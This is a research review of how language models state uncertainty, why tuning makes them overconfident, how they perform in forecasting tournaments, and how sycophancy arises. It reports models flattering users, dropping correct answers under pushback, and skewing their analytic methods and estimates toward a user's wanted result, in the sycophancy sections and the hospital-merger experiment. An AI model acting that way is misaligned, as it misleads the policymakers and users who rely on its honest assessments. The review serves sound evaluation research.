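Right-or-wrong grading, rather than raters' preferences, may explain why models guess when they are uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used tests of language models. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1 percent chance of being right had a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore encourage guessing, regardless of what raters prefer.

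In the border example, a model that assigns a 70 percent probability to an invasion has an expected score of 0.7 points for answering "yes" and 0 for declining to predict. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each test's instructions. With a penalty of 9 points, answering would have a higher expected score than declining only if the answer had more than a 90 percent chance of being right, and "yes" would have an expected score of −2.

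Kalai and colleagues also show that a base model will make errors even before any tuning. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They do not attribute these errors to preference tuning, and they cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories. Their argument is about why models guess instead of abstaining, which is a different question from why a model states a probability of 90 percent when it should have stated 70.

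Reinforcement learning on correctness alone, with no human raters, can also distort internal probabilities through the same mathematics as preference tuning. Suppose a developer trains a model on past crises and gives it 1 point for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. Among one group of crises that the model cannot tell apart, 70 percent led to invasion. "Yes" then earns 0.7 points on average and "no" earns 0.3, a gap of 0.4. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "yes" by e^4, or about 55. If the model started with odds of 70 to 30, it would finish at about 127 to 1, giving "yes" an internal probability above 99 percent, far higher than the 70 percent rate of invasion.

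Reinforcement learning may also change when a model's confidence is informative. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that in a model trained by reinforcement learning, confidence was uninformative early in the written reasoning, but confidence over a complete answer helped to filter out wrong answers. In a model trained on example answers, confidence was informative through most of the reasoning.

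Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers rather than comparisons between answers, can also worsen calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that it raised the internal probabilities of most outputs, whether or not their quality had improved. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also found that calibration worsened after supervised tuning. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability for each example word below 100 percent, reduced this effect with little loss of accuracy.

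Models may also pick up habits of wording from their training texts. People who write reference works and news reports state most facts plainly, and a model may copy their tone without having their knowledge. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traced which training texts most affected the confidence that versions of the open model OLMo 2 stated. Texts with confident or doubtful wording had more influence than texts about the subject of the question. If that holds generally, an assistant's "90 percent" may depend more on how people express confidence than on what the model has learned about the question.

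*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that a small set of components inside tuned models raised stated confidence whether or not the answer was correct. Adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. The experiment used only tuned models, so it does not show whether those components came from pretraining or developed later.

The chat format also matters, though estimates of its effect differ. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning added 13.1 points of calibration error and the chat format added another 2.7. In Huang and colleagues' study, removing the chat format from three tuned models eliminated 49 to 85 percent of the increase in near-certain errors. Huang and colleagues, too, conclude that the model's changed weights account for most of that increase, but their counts suggest otherwise. The estimates may differ because the format affects extreme errors more than average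 ones, or short factual answers more than multiple choice.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues traced part of the effect to whether an answer seems to come from the assistant or the user. They showed models the same answer, presented either as the assistant's own or as the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models gave percentages that were 18 points higher on average when the answer was presented as the assistant's. A tendency to flatter users would produce the opposite result. An analyst who asks an assistant how sure it is of a draft it has just written may therefore get a higher figure than one who pastes the same draft into a new conversation and asks there.

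Finally, developers sometimes penalize hedges on purpose. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, an automatic rule counts words such as "possibly", "probably" and "perhaps". The rule allows more of these words in longer descriptions. Each word beyond the allowance cuts the reward by about 10 percent, and five cut it by about 39 percent. The developers had a good reason for the penalty, because hedging everything could otherwise shield a model from the automated judge. But "probably" is close to one of ICD 203's standard terms, so applying the same rule to intelligence drafts would penalize required wording as well as evasion.

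### Experiments that separate these causes

To isolate the effect of preference tuning, researchers need copies of one model from immediately before and after that step. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised tuning only, and one that also had DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is good evidence that the preference step caused the miscalibration in that case, but it does not show how much was due to the raters' preferences and how much to the way DPO pushes probabilities apart.

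Huang and colleagues found a compatible pattern when they followed a Llama 3.1 model through the stages of its training. Supervised tuning narrowed the model's choice of answers. Preference tuning then widened the gap in probability between its top answer and the others, which gave some wrong answers extremely high probabilities.

Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison for wording. They asked three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to include expressions of certainty in their answers. The base and supervised versions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version did the opposite. The raters in the preference data had not favoured emphatic phrases, so the RLHF version cannot simply have copied their preferences. The change may have come from the penalty on hedges, since a model that is asked to express certainty but avoids hedges is left mainly with emphatic phrases.

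The designs compare as follows.

| Design | What it isolates | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of phrases in chosen and rejected texts | What raters accepted | Wording and the quality of the answer |
| Same answer scored with different wording | The reward model's bias | Raters' taste and the reward model's own habits |
| Base model against released model | The effect of tuning as a whole | All the stages of tuning |
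| Model before and after DPO | The preference step | Raters' taste and the training method |
| Same training with a corrected reward model | The reward model's effect on stated confidence | Where the reward model's bias came from |
| Tuned model with and without the chat format | The format | The stages of tuning |

No experiment reviewed here traces the effect of raters' measured preferences through the reward model to an assistant's wording. A direct test would train otherwise identical assistants on comparisons from raters who preferred unhedged drafts, comparisons from raters who preferred calibrated drafts, and comparisons with randomly assigned preferences. The assistants trained on random preferences would show how much overconfidence the training method produces on its own.

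### How far the results apply to 2026 assistants

The GPT-3 models that Zhou and colleagues tested are long obsolete, as are the assistants in Tian and colleagues' experiments, so their error rates cannot be assumed to hold for current products. The evidence that reward models are biased against hedges is more current, since Fein and colleagues found this bias in models near the top of the 2026 rankings. But they studied open reward models, and the companies behind the leading assistants may use different ones or correct for the bias.

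Comparisons of base models with their tuned versions have continued to show a loss of calibration in newer families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Researchers can make these comparisons only when a developer has released both versions, so outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's 2023 test on a leading assistant whose base model is private. The largest model in the 2026 comparisons has 70 billion parameters.

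Most of these tests also asked for an immediate answer, whereas current assistants often reason at length first, which may change the result. When Leng and colleagues let their Llama 3 assistant reason in writing, ordinary RLHF lowered its calibration error on five of six tests. Developers now combine preference tuning with more training on checkable tasks. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that this will keep damaging calibration as long as developers optimize for accuracy alone. A developer could avoid the predicted damage by rewarding well-calibrated answers.

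Nearly all the questions in these experiments had settled answers, such as a capital city or the solution to a sum, so the reward can depend on correctness as well as style. Style may count for more in forecasts, such as the two border drafts, because their answers are not yet known.

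## Measurements of the uncertainty that assistants state

An analyst who uses an AI assistant needs to know what probability "likely" represents when the assistant uses it, and how often its claims prove true when it gives them a 90 percent chance. Researchers have measured both, mostly with short questions. Forecasting tournaments now add a harder test, using events whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

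### What assistants take the words to mean

Older language models performed near chance when tested on whether they could tell estimative words apart. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) gave models a short description and two versions of a conclusion, one of which used a word expressing a probability at least 40 percentage points off. For example, after a description of a man taking a picture, a model should find "It is certain that a man takes a picture" more plausible than the same sentence with "unlikely". Two researchers who tried the task were right about 90 percent of the time. GPT-2 was right 46 percent of the time and RoBERTa 53 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent.

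Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, placed 17 estimative expressions in short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked five models how probable the event was. They compared the answers with numbers that 123 people had given for the same expressions in a survey. GPT-4's median figures matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". But its answers differed significantly from people's on 12 of the 17 expressions, by 10 points on "probable" and "unlikely" and by 15 on "likely".

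USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) reports that chatbots mean 80 percent by "likely", while people take it to mean 65 percent. A reader would therefore think the assistant is less sure than it is, which is surprising if one expects assistants to overclaim. Both figures fall within the 55 to 80 percent range that ICD 203 gives for "likely", so the directive's scale would not reveal the misunderstanding, but including the percentage in the sentence would.

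Changing the language had a larger effect. When Tang and colleagues translated the sentences into Chinese, GPT-4's median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points and its median for "we doubt" by 40. ERNIE-4, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, also differed by 40 points from the English-speaking respondents on "we doubt". The translation may explain the differences on "we doubt", since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". An analyst who has an assistant translate foreign reporting would still want to check such words against the original.

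The results for gender are weaker. Tang and colleagues wrote sentences about habits, such as "She probably orders the same dish at that restaurant", and found that changing "she" to "he" made almost no difference. The models' figures for these sentences were more uniform than people's and, the researchers report, further from people's figures than they were for the other sentences. But these sentences differed from the others in more than gender, and the survey had no comparable context, so this is poor evidence that gender itself changes how models interpret expressions of probability.

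More recent models assign probability words much the same numbers as people do, though somewhat higher. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number for each of 11 words presented without a surrounding sentence. They compared the averages with the combined results of 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people, so the models' numbers for these two words are about five points higher on average.

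The gap between models and people was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent on average and people at about 37 percent. The ICD 203 scale does not include the word, but its term for the models' figure would be "roughly even chance" and its term for people's would be "unlikely".

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model's words and numbers were consistent. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100, asked for the phrase that best described it, then showed the model its own phrase in a separate query and asked for a number. The table shows how far the second number was from the first, on average. For comparison, one row gives the calculated result for someone who always chose the right ICD 203 term and read it back as the midpoint of its band. That person would be off by 4.6 points because the bands are wide.

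| Model or comparison | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Perfect use of the seven ICD 203 bands | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Always answering 50 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |

The best models therefore lose about as little in translating between numbers and words as a perfect user of the directive's seven-phrase scale, although they were free to use more phrases. Small models do worse. GPT-5.4 nano performed worse than if it had ignored the number, and once, when asked to explain its reading of "impossible", it interpreted the word as 90 percent.

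These tests remove the context that an analyst's sentence would have. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same uncertainty word a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. People do this too, but much less. An assistant summarizing a report could therefore turn a source's "likely" into a figure that partly reflects the model's own view of the claim.

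### What the words are worth in use

A model can define a probability word as people do and still misuse it. Tang and colleagues gave 20 measurements to GPT-4 and asked it to choose a word for the chance that the next one would be below 99. In one question, 12 of the 20 were below 99, so "likely" was the natural choice. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four of their measures of consistency, but it often kept the same word when it should have chosen a different one to fit the numbers.

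Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had GPT-4o answer school-level science questions and express its uncertainty in words. They then fitted a value to each expression, choosing the values that best predicted which answers were correct.

| Expression | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | People's reading | ICD 203 band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 68% | 92% | 95–99% |
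| I think | 71% | 63% | – |
| Very likely | 36% | 85% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 0% | 66% | 55–80% |

The exact values in the table deserve little weight. Taken literally, they mean that GPT-4o's "very likely" answers were usually wrong. But "very likely" has the same fitted value, to three decimal places, as "can" and "reasonable to assume", which suggests that the fit had few examples of each. The method also moves the values of expressions that share sequences of letters, such as "likely" and "unlikely", closer together.

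In a more reassuring result from the same experiments, Duan and colleagues ranked answers by how sure their wording ordinarily sounds to people. This ranking separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, including GPT-4o on the science questions. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where surer wording went slightly more often with wrong answers. The wording usually carries some information about whether an answer is right, but how much depends on the subject, and no fixed table can convert it into reliable probabilities.

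### Stated confidence on questions with known answers

Most researchers avoid having to interpret words by asking for a number. A typical prompt asks for an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 100. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 publications on how language models express uncertainty and found that 61 percent of the methods used numbers, while 19 percent dealt with uncertainty expressed as a natural part of the answer.

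Researchers usually score the confidence that assistants state by expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Suppose an assistant gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with 70 percent confidence, of which 30 are right. Accuracy is 80 percent in the first group and 75 percent in the second, so the gaps are 10 and 5 points. The calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 points. This figure does not show that the assistant was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

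Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same 250 trivia questions in different scenarios. In one, the model was an employee trying to impress a boss, and in another it was a suspect under interrogation. Calibration differed drastically between scenarios. It differed just as much between exam subjects when the researchers used exam questions instead. The worst errors in the study reached 44 points.

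An assistant's score on trivia is therefore a poor guide to its calibration on missile programmes. Newer models have replaced all six of these, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues still measured large errors in open models in 2026. A 2026 review by Steyvers and Peters, as summarized by Petridis and colleagues, finds that models' stated confidence is less reliable than their internal probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. Tian and colleagues, however, found the reverse for some 2023 assistants.

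### Hedges that nobody asked for

Analysts will often ask an assistant for a draft without mentioning confidence, which leaves the assistant to determine what uncertainty the draft expresses. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots extracts from news articles and asked them to identify details such as the headline, publisher and date. As Ulmer and colleagues recount, ChatGPT was wrong 67 percent of the time, hedged in 7.5 percent of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if all of those hedges were in wrong answers, about nine in ten wrong answers had none.

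Ulmer and colleagues scored hedges without turning them into numbers by counting how often emphatic and hedged answers were right. They used Yule's Y, a statistic that is 1 if every emphatic answer is right and every hedged one wrong, 0 if the wording is unrelated to accuracy, and −1 if every emphatic answer is wrong and every hedged one right. For example, a model whose emphatic answers are right 40 times and wrong 10 times, and whose hedged answers are right 20 times and wrong 30 times, would score 0.42. Depending on the scene and the subject, the commercial models' scores ranged from perfect to negative, where a negative score means that emphatic answers were right less often than hedged ones.

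Another method compares how decisively an answer is worded with how consistently the model gives it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a version in which a second model splits an answer into separate claims, rates how decisively each is worded, and checks each against fresh answers to the same question. If an assistant writes "State A will invade", but only seven of ten fresh answers agree, the wording is about 30 percentage points too decisive. The paper takes its numerical values for hedges from surveys of people.

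This method is attractive for intelligence questions because it does not require knowing the outcome, but a model can be consistently wrong. An assistant that had learned the 2002 consensus on Iraq might have written "has chemical weapons" in ten answers out of ten, and the method would have given that unhedged wording a perfect score.

None of these methods checks whether the number and the prose agree within one answer. Ulmer and colleagues scored the two separately, and most of their models used only one or neither when the prompts specified no particular scenario. The consistency test by Petridis and colleagues compares words with numbers, but not within an assessment. These methods could therefore miss an assistant that writes "State A will invade" in a draft but puts the chance at 70 percent when the analyst asks. Researchers could measure agreement fairly easily by collecting drafts,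 asking the assistant for a probability after each one, and counting how often it fell within the ICD 203 band for the likelihood term in the draft.

### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions are the nearest public equivalent of an intelligence estimate, and assistants have quickly become better at answering them. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70 percent forecast that State A will invade scores 0.09 if it invades and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

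Early results were poor. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that single models without access to current information performed near chance in a 2023 study. It also cites Nel (2025), who tested leading models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. Those models were systematically overconfident, and most would have scored better by giving every question the average frequency as its probability.

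ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected that models would catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

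The human half of that comparison dates from 2024, when the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench. They answered different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed snapshot of human performance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

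ForecastBench also has two kinds of question. Some are made from templates applied to public data, including a database of armed conflict, and looking up how often something has happened before helps to answer them. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and entrants also receive the current market price for these. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the scores up to 11 August 2026 and found that 442 entrants had done worse than that price. After correcting for testing 527 entrants at once, it found none that had beaten the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A good score on these questions may therefore depend heavily on the crowd's forecast, and an analyst with a classified question has no market price to start from.

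Tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoid the problem of the old baseline because people and bots (forecasting programs built on language models) answer the same questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions about events from January to May. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of professional forecasters in each season. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

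| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the result applies to the best systems, not a typical one. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place in a separate Metaculus contest on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

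Most of the leading entries are more elaborate than the assistants analysts use. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects several models' forecasts and has another model combine them. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose assistants are only about six months behind the specialized systems.

Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, tested models closer to what an analyst would have. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched the web before each of the tournament's 104 matches and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. All four favoured the same result in 92 percent of matches. Football has obvious favourites, so much of this agreement is natural. Still, an agency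 that checked one company's assistant against another's would often get the same judgement from both.

Guo also gave each model the final score and asked it to reflect on its forecast. When their favoured result had not happened, the models said they had made an error in 36 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the model. Saying so more often is not necessarily more honest, since a team with a 60 percent chance of winning should fail to win four times in ten.

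### Whether the forecasts are too bold or too timid

An overall score does not show whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose 70 percent of crises of a certain kind end in invasion. A forecaster who always says 90 percent has an average Brier score of 0.25, and so does one who always says 50 percent. The correct forecast of 70 percent would score better, at 0.21. The first two forecasters would tie on a leaderboard, though a policymaker would act very differently on their advice.

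The scores limit how poorly calibrated the best systems can be. An error of 20 percentage points on every forecast adds 0.04 to the Brier score, more than twice the gap that used to separate superforecasters from the best models. A system that scores as well as the superforecasters could have errors that large only if it were much better than they are at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Nel's finding of systematic overconfidence in 2025 therefore probably does not hold for the leading forecasting systems of 2026, although it may still hold for ordinary assistants.

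There is little evidence of the opposite fault, a retreat toward 50 percent. In tests by Petridis and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes answered 50 percent because it had no further context, even when the word it was given was "impossible", but this was a small model misreading its task. To find out whether larger assistants are underconfident about real events, researchers would have to publish what share of events happened at each forecast level, as Mandel and Barnes did for the Canadian analysts, who were underconfident.

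### What these tests leave out

Tournament questions have a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer, but many intelligence questions have neither. For example, waiting 30 days in October 2002 would not have settled whether Iraq had chemical weapons. Alexander notes that even within forecasting, it is not yet known how well AI systems' success carries over to less standard questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another.

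Forecasting systems also work from different evidence. They usually receive a short question and find their own public sources, while the analyst in the border example has three reports that no search engine can reach, two of them from the same source. Skill at finding news and historical frequencies may help little with these reports. Tournaments score only the number, so a system could win one and still write a flat draft.

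The largest omission is analytic confidence. A Brier score, like every measure of calibration described above, would treat a 70 percent forecast based on three independent reports the same as one based only on how often past crises ended in war. Researchers could test for analytic confidence by asking assistants to state it with each forecast, then adding new evidence and checking whether the "low confidence" forecasts changed the most.

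## Tests of whether assistants fit an assessment to its reader

A policymaker's request often hints at the answer they hope for, while forecasting tournament questions do not. A good tournament score would not show whether an assistant meets ICD 203's requirement that analysis be independent of its audience. An assistant could give the same events a probability of 80 percent for hawkish readers and 60 percent for dovish readers and still be right on average. Someone would have to compare the two sets of drafts to notice the tilt.

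### Four forms of sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours with different triggers. The table illustrates four of them using the example of State A, assuming that the reports support a figure of 70 percent.

| Behaviour | Trigger | Fault in the draft | What the standards call for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a stated view | The minister mentions a belief that State A is bluffing | The probability falls to 40 percent | 70 percent, with reasons to doubt that it is a bluff |
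| Giving way when challenged | The minister objects to the figure without giving a reason | An apology and a lower figure | 70 percent, and a note of what evidence would change it |
| Accepting a loaded premise | The minister asks why State A has decided to invade | A list of motives | A statement that no report shows a decision, then possible motives |
| Choosing steps that yield the wanted result | The minister asks for an analysis showing that State A will invade | Three reports count as three independent sources, and the exercise disappears | The shared source counts once, and the exercise stays in |

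The last behaviour is the hardest to detect, because the draft may not contain a single sentence that openly agrees with the minister.

Similar replies can also come from different processes inside a model. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three hypothesized modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode correctly 57.8 percent of the time, but the modes were perfectly separable in the models' internal activity from the fourteenth layer onward. A developer who corrects one mode may therefore leave others intact.

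### Early evidence from assistants and raters

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of five assistants, including Claude 2 and GPT-4. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it, and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Even a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27 percent. When a prompt attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the wrong name in their analysis, although they could identify the real poet when asked.

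To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of those choices. But no single feature had an effect of more than about 6 percentage points on the probability that raters chose a response, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

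Training can amplify a preference of that size, as the arithmetic for the two border drafts showed. But when Sharma and colleagues selected responses that scored higher on the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in late April 2025, then began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI initially attributed this to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in an explanation reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

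According to the later account, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The company believed that together these weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment. Because it had made several changes at once, the episode cannot show how much the users' ratings contributed.

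OpenAI's checks before release also failed in a way that an intelligence agency could repeat. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. An agency that chose an assistant by asking its analysts which one they liked would be relying on the same sort of evidence as OpenAI's user trial.

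OpenAI also saw cases in which memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. An assistant that remembers a minister's past remarks has clues to the minister's views even when the latest request is neutral.

### Flattery in personal advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) compared human advisers with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On average, the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design. The models endorsed the writer's actions 51 percent of the time.

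The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that did not endorse their actions. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses higher and were more inclined to use it again. Part of the difference may have arisen because the comparison model disapproved of participants' actions instead of staying neutral.

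Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". In another experiment, a neutral, machine-like style influenced people's judgments of their own conduct about as much as a warm one. The dry tone of an intelligence draft may therefore offer a policymaker little protection against sycophancy. However, Cheng and colleagues tested advice about personal conduct. People want to think well of themselves, and that desire may be stronger or weaker than a policymaker's attachment to a policy.

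### How much preference tuning adds

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out that preference tuning under light training pressure should make a model more sycophantic when the reward model gives higher average scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake than to answers that correct it. To see how often agreeing answers score higher, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in a set and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

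They next had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and made the model more truthful on the others.

Their analysis also implies that preference tuning has the most influence when the starting model is about equally likely to agree or disagree with the user. If p is the starting model's probability of agreeing, the change in p under light training is proportional to p × (1 − p) times the gap in average reward. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees once in 100 times. For the same reward gap, the effect would be about 25 times as large on an open question, such as whether State A will invade, as on a settled fact that the model reliably gets right.

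In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) think preference tuning plays only a secondary role in sycophancy. They measured it at successive stages of training in three families of open models. After training on example answers alone, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest rise after the example stage came from a different kind of training, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which raised OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions from 81.8 to 93.5 percent.

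This does not fully rule out human preferences as a cause. OpenAI writes that the example answers it uses come from people "or existing models". If an existing model has learned to please raters, a new model trained on its answers could learn the same habit before its own preference tuning begins. Yang and colleagues did not test this possibility.

The form of sycophancy also matters. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models. Even before tuning, the base models shifted toward a claim in the question, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. They mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every tuned version dropped correct answers after such objections more often than its base model. In the model families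 with a separate stage of training on examples, this weakness had appeared by the end of that stage.

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, base models abandoned correct answers 59 to 78 percent of the time. The difference may be due to the users' objections, which escalated from a simple denial to arguments and citations. A base model that keeps its answer when a user merely expresses doubt may still change it when given what looks like evidence.

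### An analysis with a wanted answer

All of these tests use short questions or personal advice. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) comes closer to an analyst's work by giving models data to analyse and telling them which result the user wants. It distinguishes "intelligence", the capacity to reach the right conclusion, from "integrity", letting the evidence alone determine the conclusion. In the border case, an analyst who does not know how to check for a shared source lacks intelligence in this sense, while one who knows how but skips the check when the minister wants a war lacks integrity.

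The two faults can produce identical drafts, so the researchers needed a problem with a known answer and more than one way of asking for it. They invented five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. After the mergers, prices rose gradually by 7 to 10 percent in three of six departments and did not change in the others. The average increase across all departments was 4.17 percent by the end. A simpler but still sound analysis that averaged over the whole period after the mergers would find an increase of about 2 percent.

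In each run, a model received the same data with one of three requests. The neutral request asked it to "determine" the effect of mergers on prices. Another began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and the third asked the model to show that hospitals did not. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all of which could run code. They repeated each request 30 times, or 15 for Google's models, and ran everything again with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 analyses.

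Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 gave much lower estimates when asked to show that prices had not risen than under the neutral request. These four were among the most accurate models under the neutral request, so they could have given better answers. Asking the better models to show that prices had risen generally pushed their estimates up. Across all 14 models, newer ones tended to be more accurate but less stable, and the results for shops followed the same pattern.

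The requests changed the models' methods as well as their numbers. Models most often took the standard precaution of controlling for lasting differences between hospitals when the request was neutral. Few allowed for the gradual rise in prices, an adjustment that makes the increase look larger. Those that did were disproportionately the most advanced models, and they did so when asked to show an increase. The adjustment was right for these data, so a reviewer who checked only that step would have approved it, but the models were wrong to use it mainly when it favoured the user. An assistant could do the same in the border case by citing how often past crises ended in war only when the minister expects war.

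The evidence that requests changed the estimates is stronger than the evidence that ability and integrity conflict. Allen and Peterson measure instability as the fall in a model's estimate divided by its neutral estimate. A model whose estimate falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent scores 0.75. A less accurate model whose estimate falls from 15 percent to 13 percent scores only 0.13, although the drop is larger (2 points rather than 1.5). Some of the apparent conflict could therefore come from the formula.

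One could also object that "I want to show" is an instruction to argue a case, which a helpful assistant might reasonably follow. The researchers answer that an assistant can present its findings charitably without changing the estimates. That answer is convincing for intelligence work, since ICD 203 forbids analysts to distort an assessment to advocate for a policy. Still, the hospital experiment tested only instructions, and an assistant that obeys one might not change its estimates if it merely learned what the reader hoped. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) mentions both a researcher's stated expectation and an instruction to seek supporting evidence as cues that could bias an analysis.

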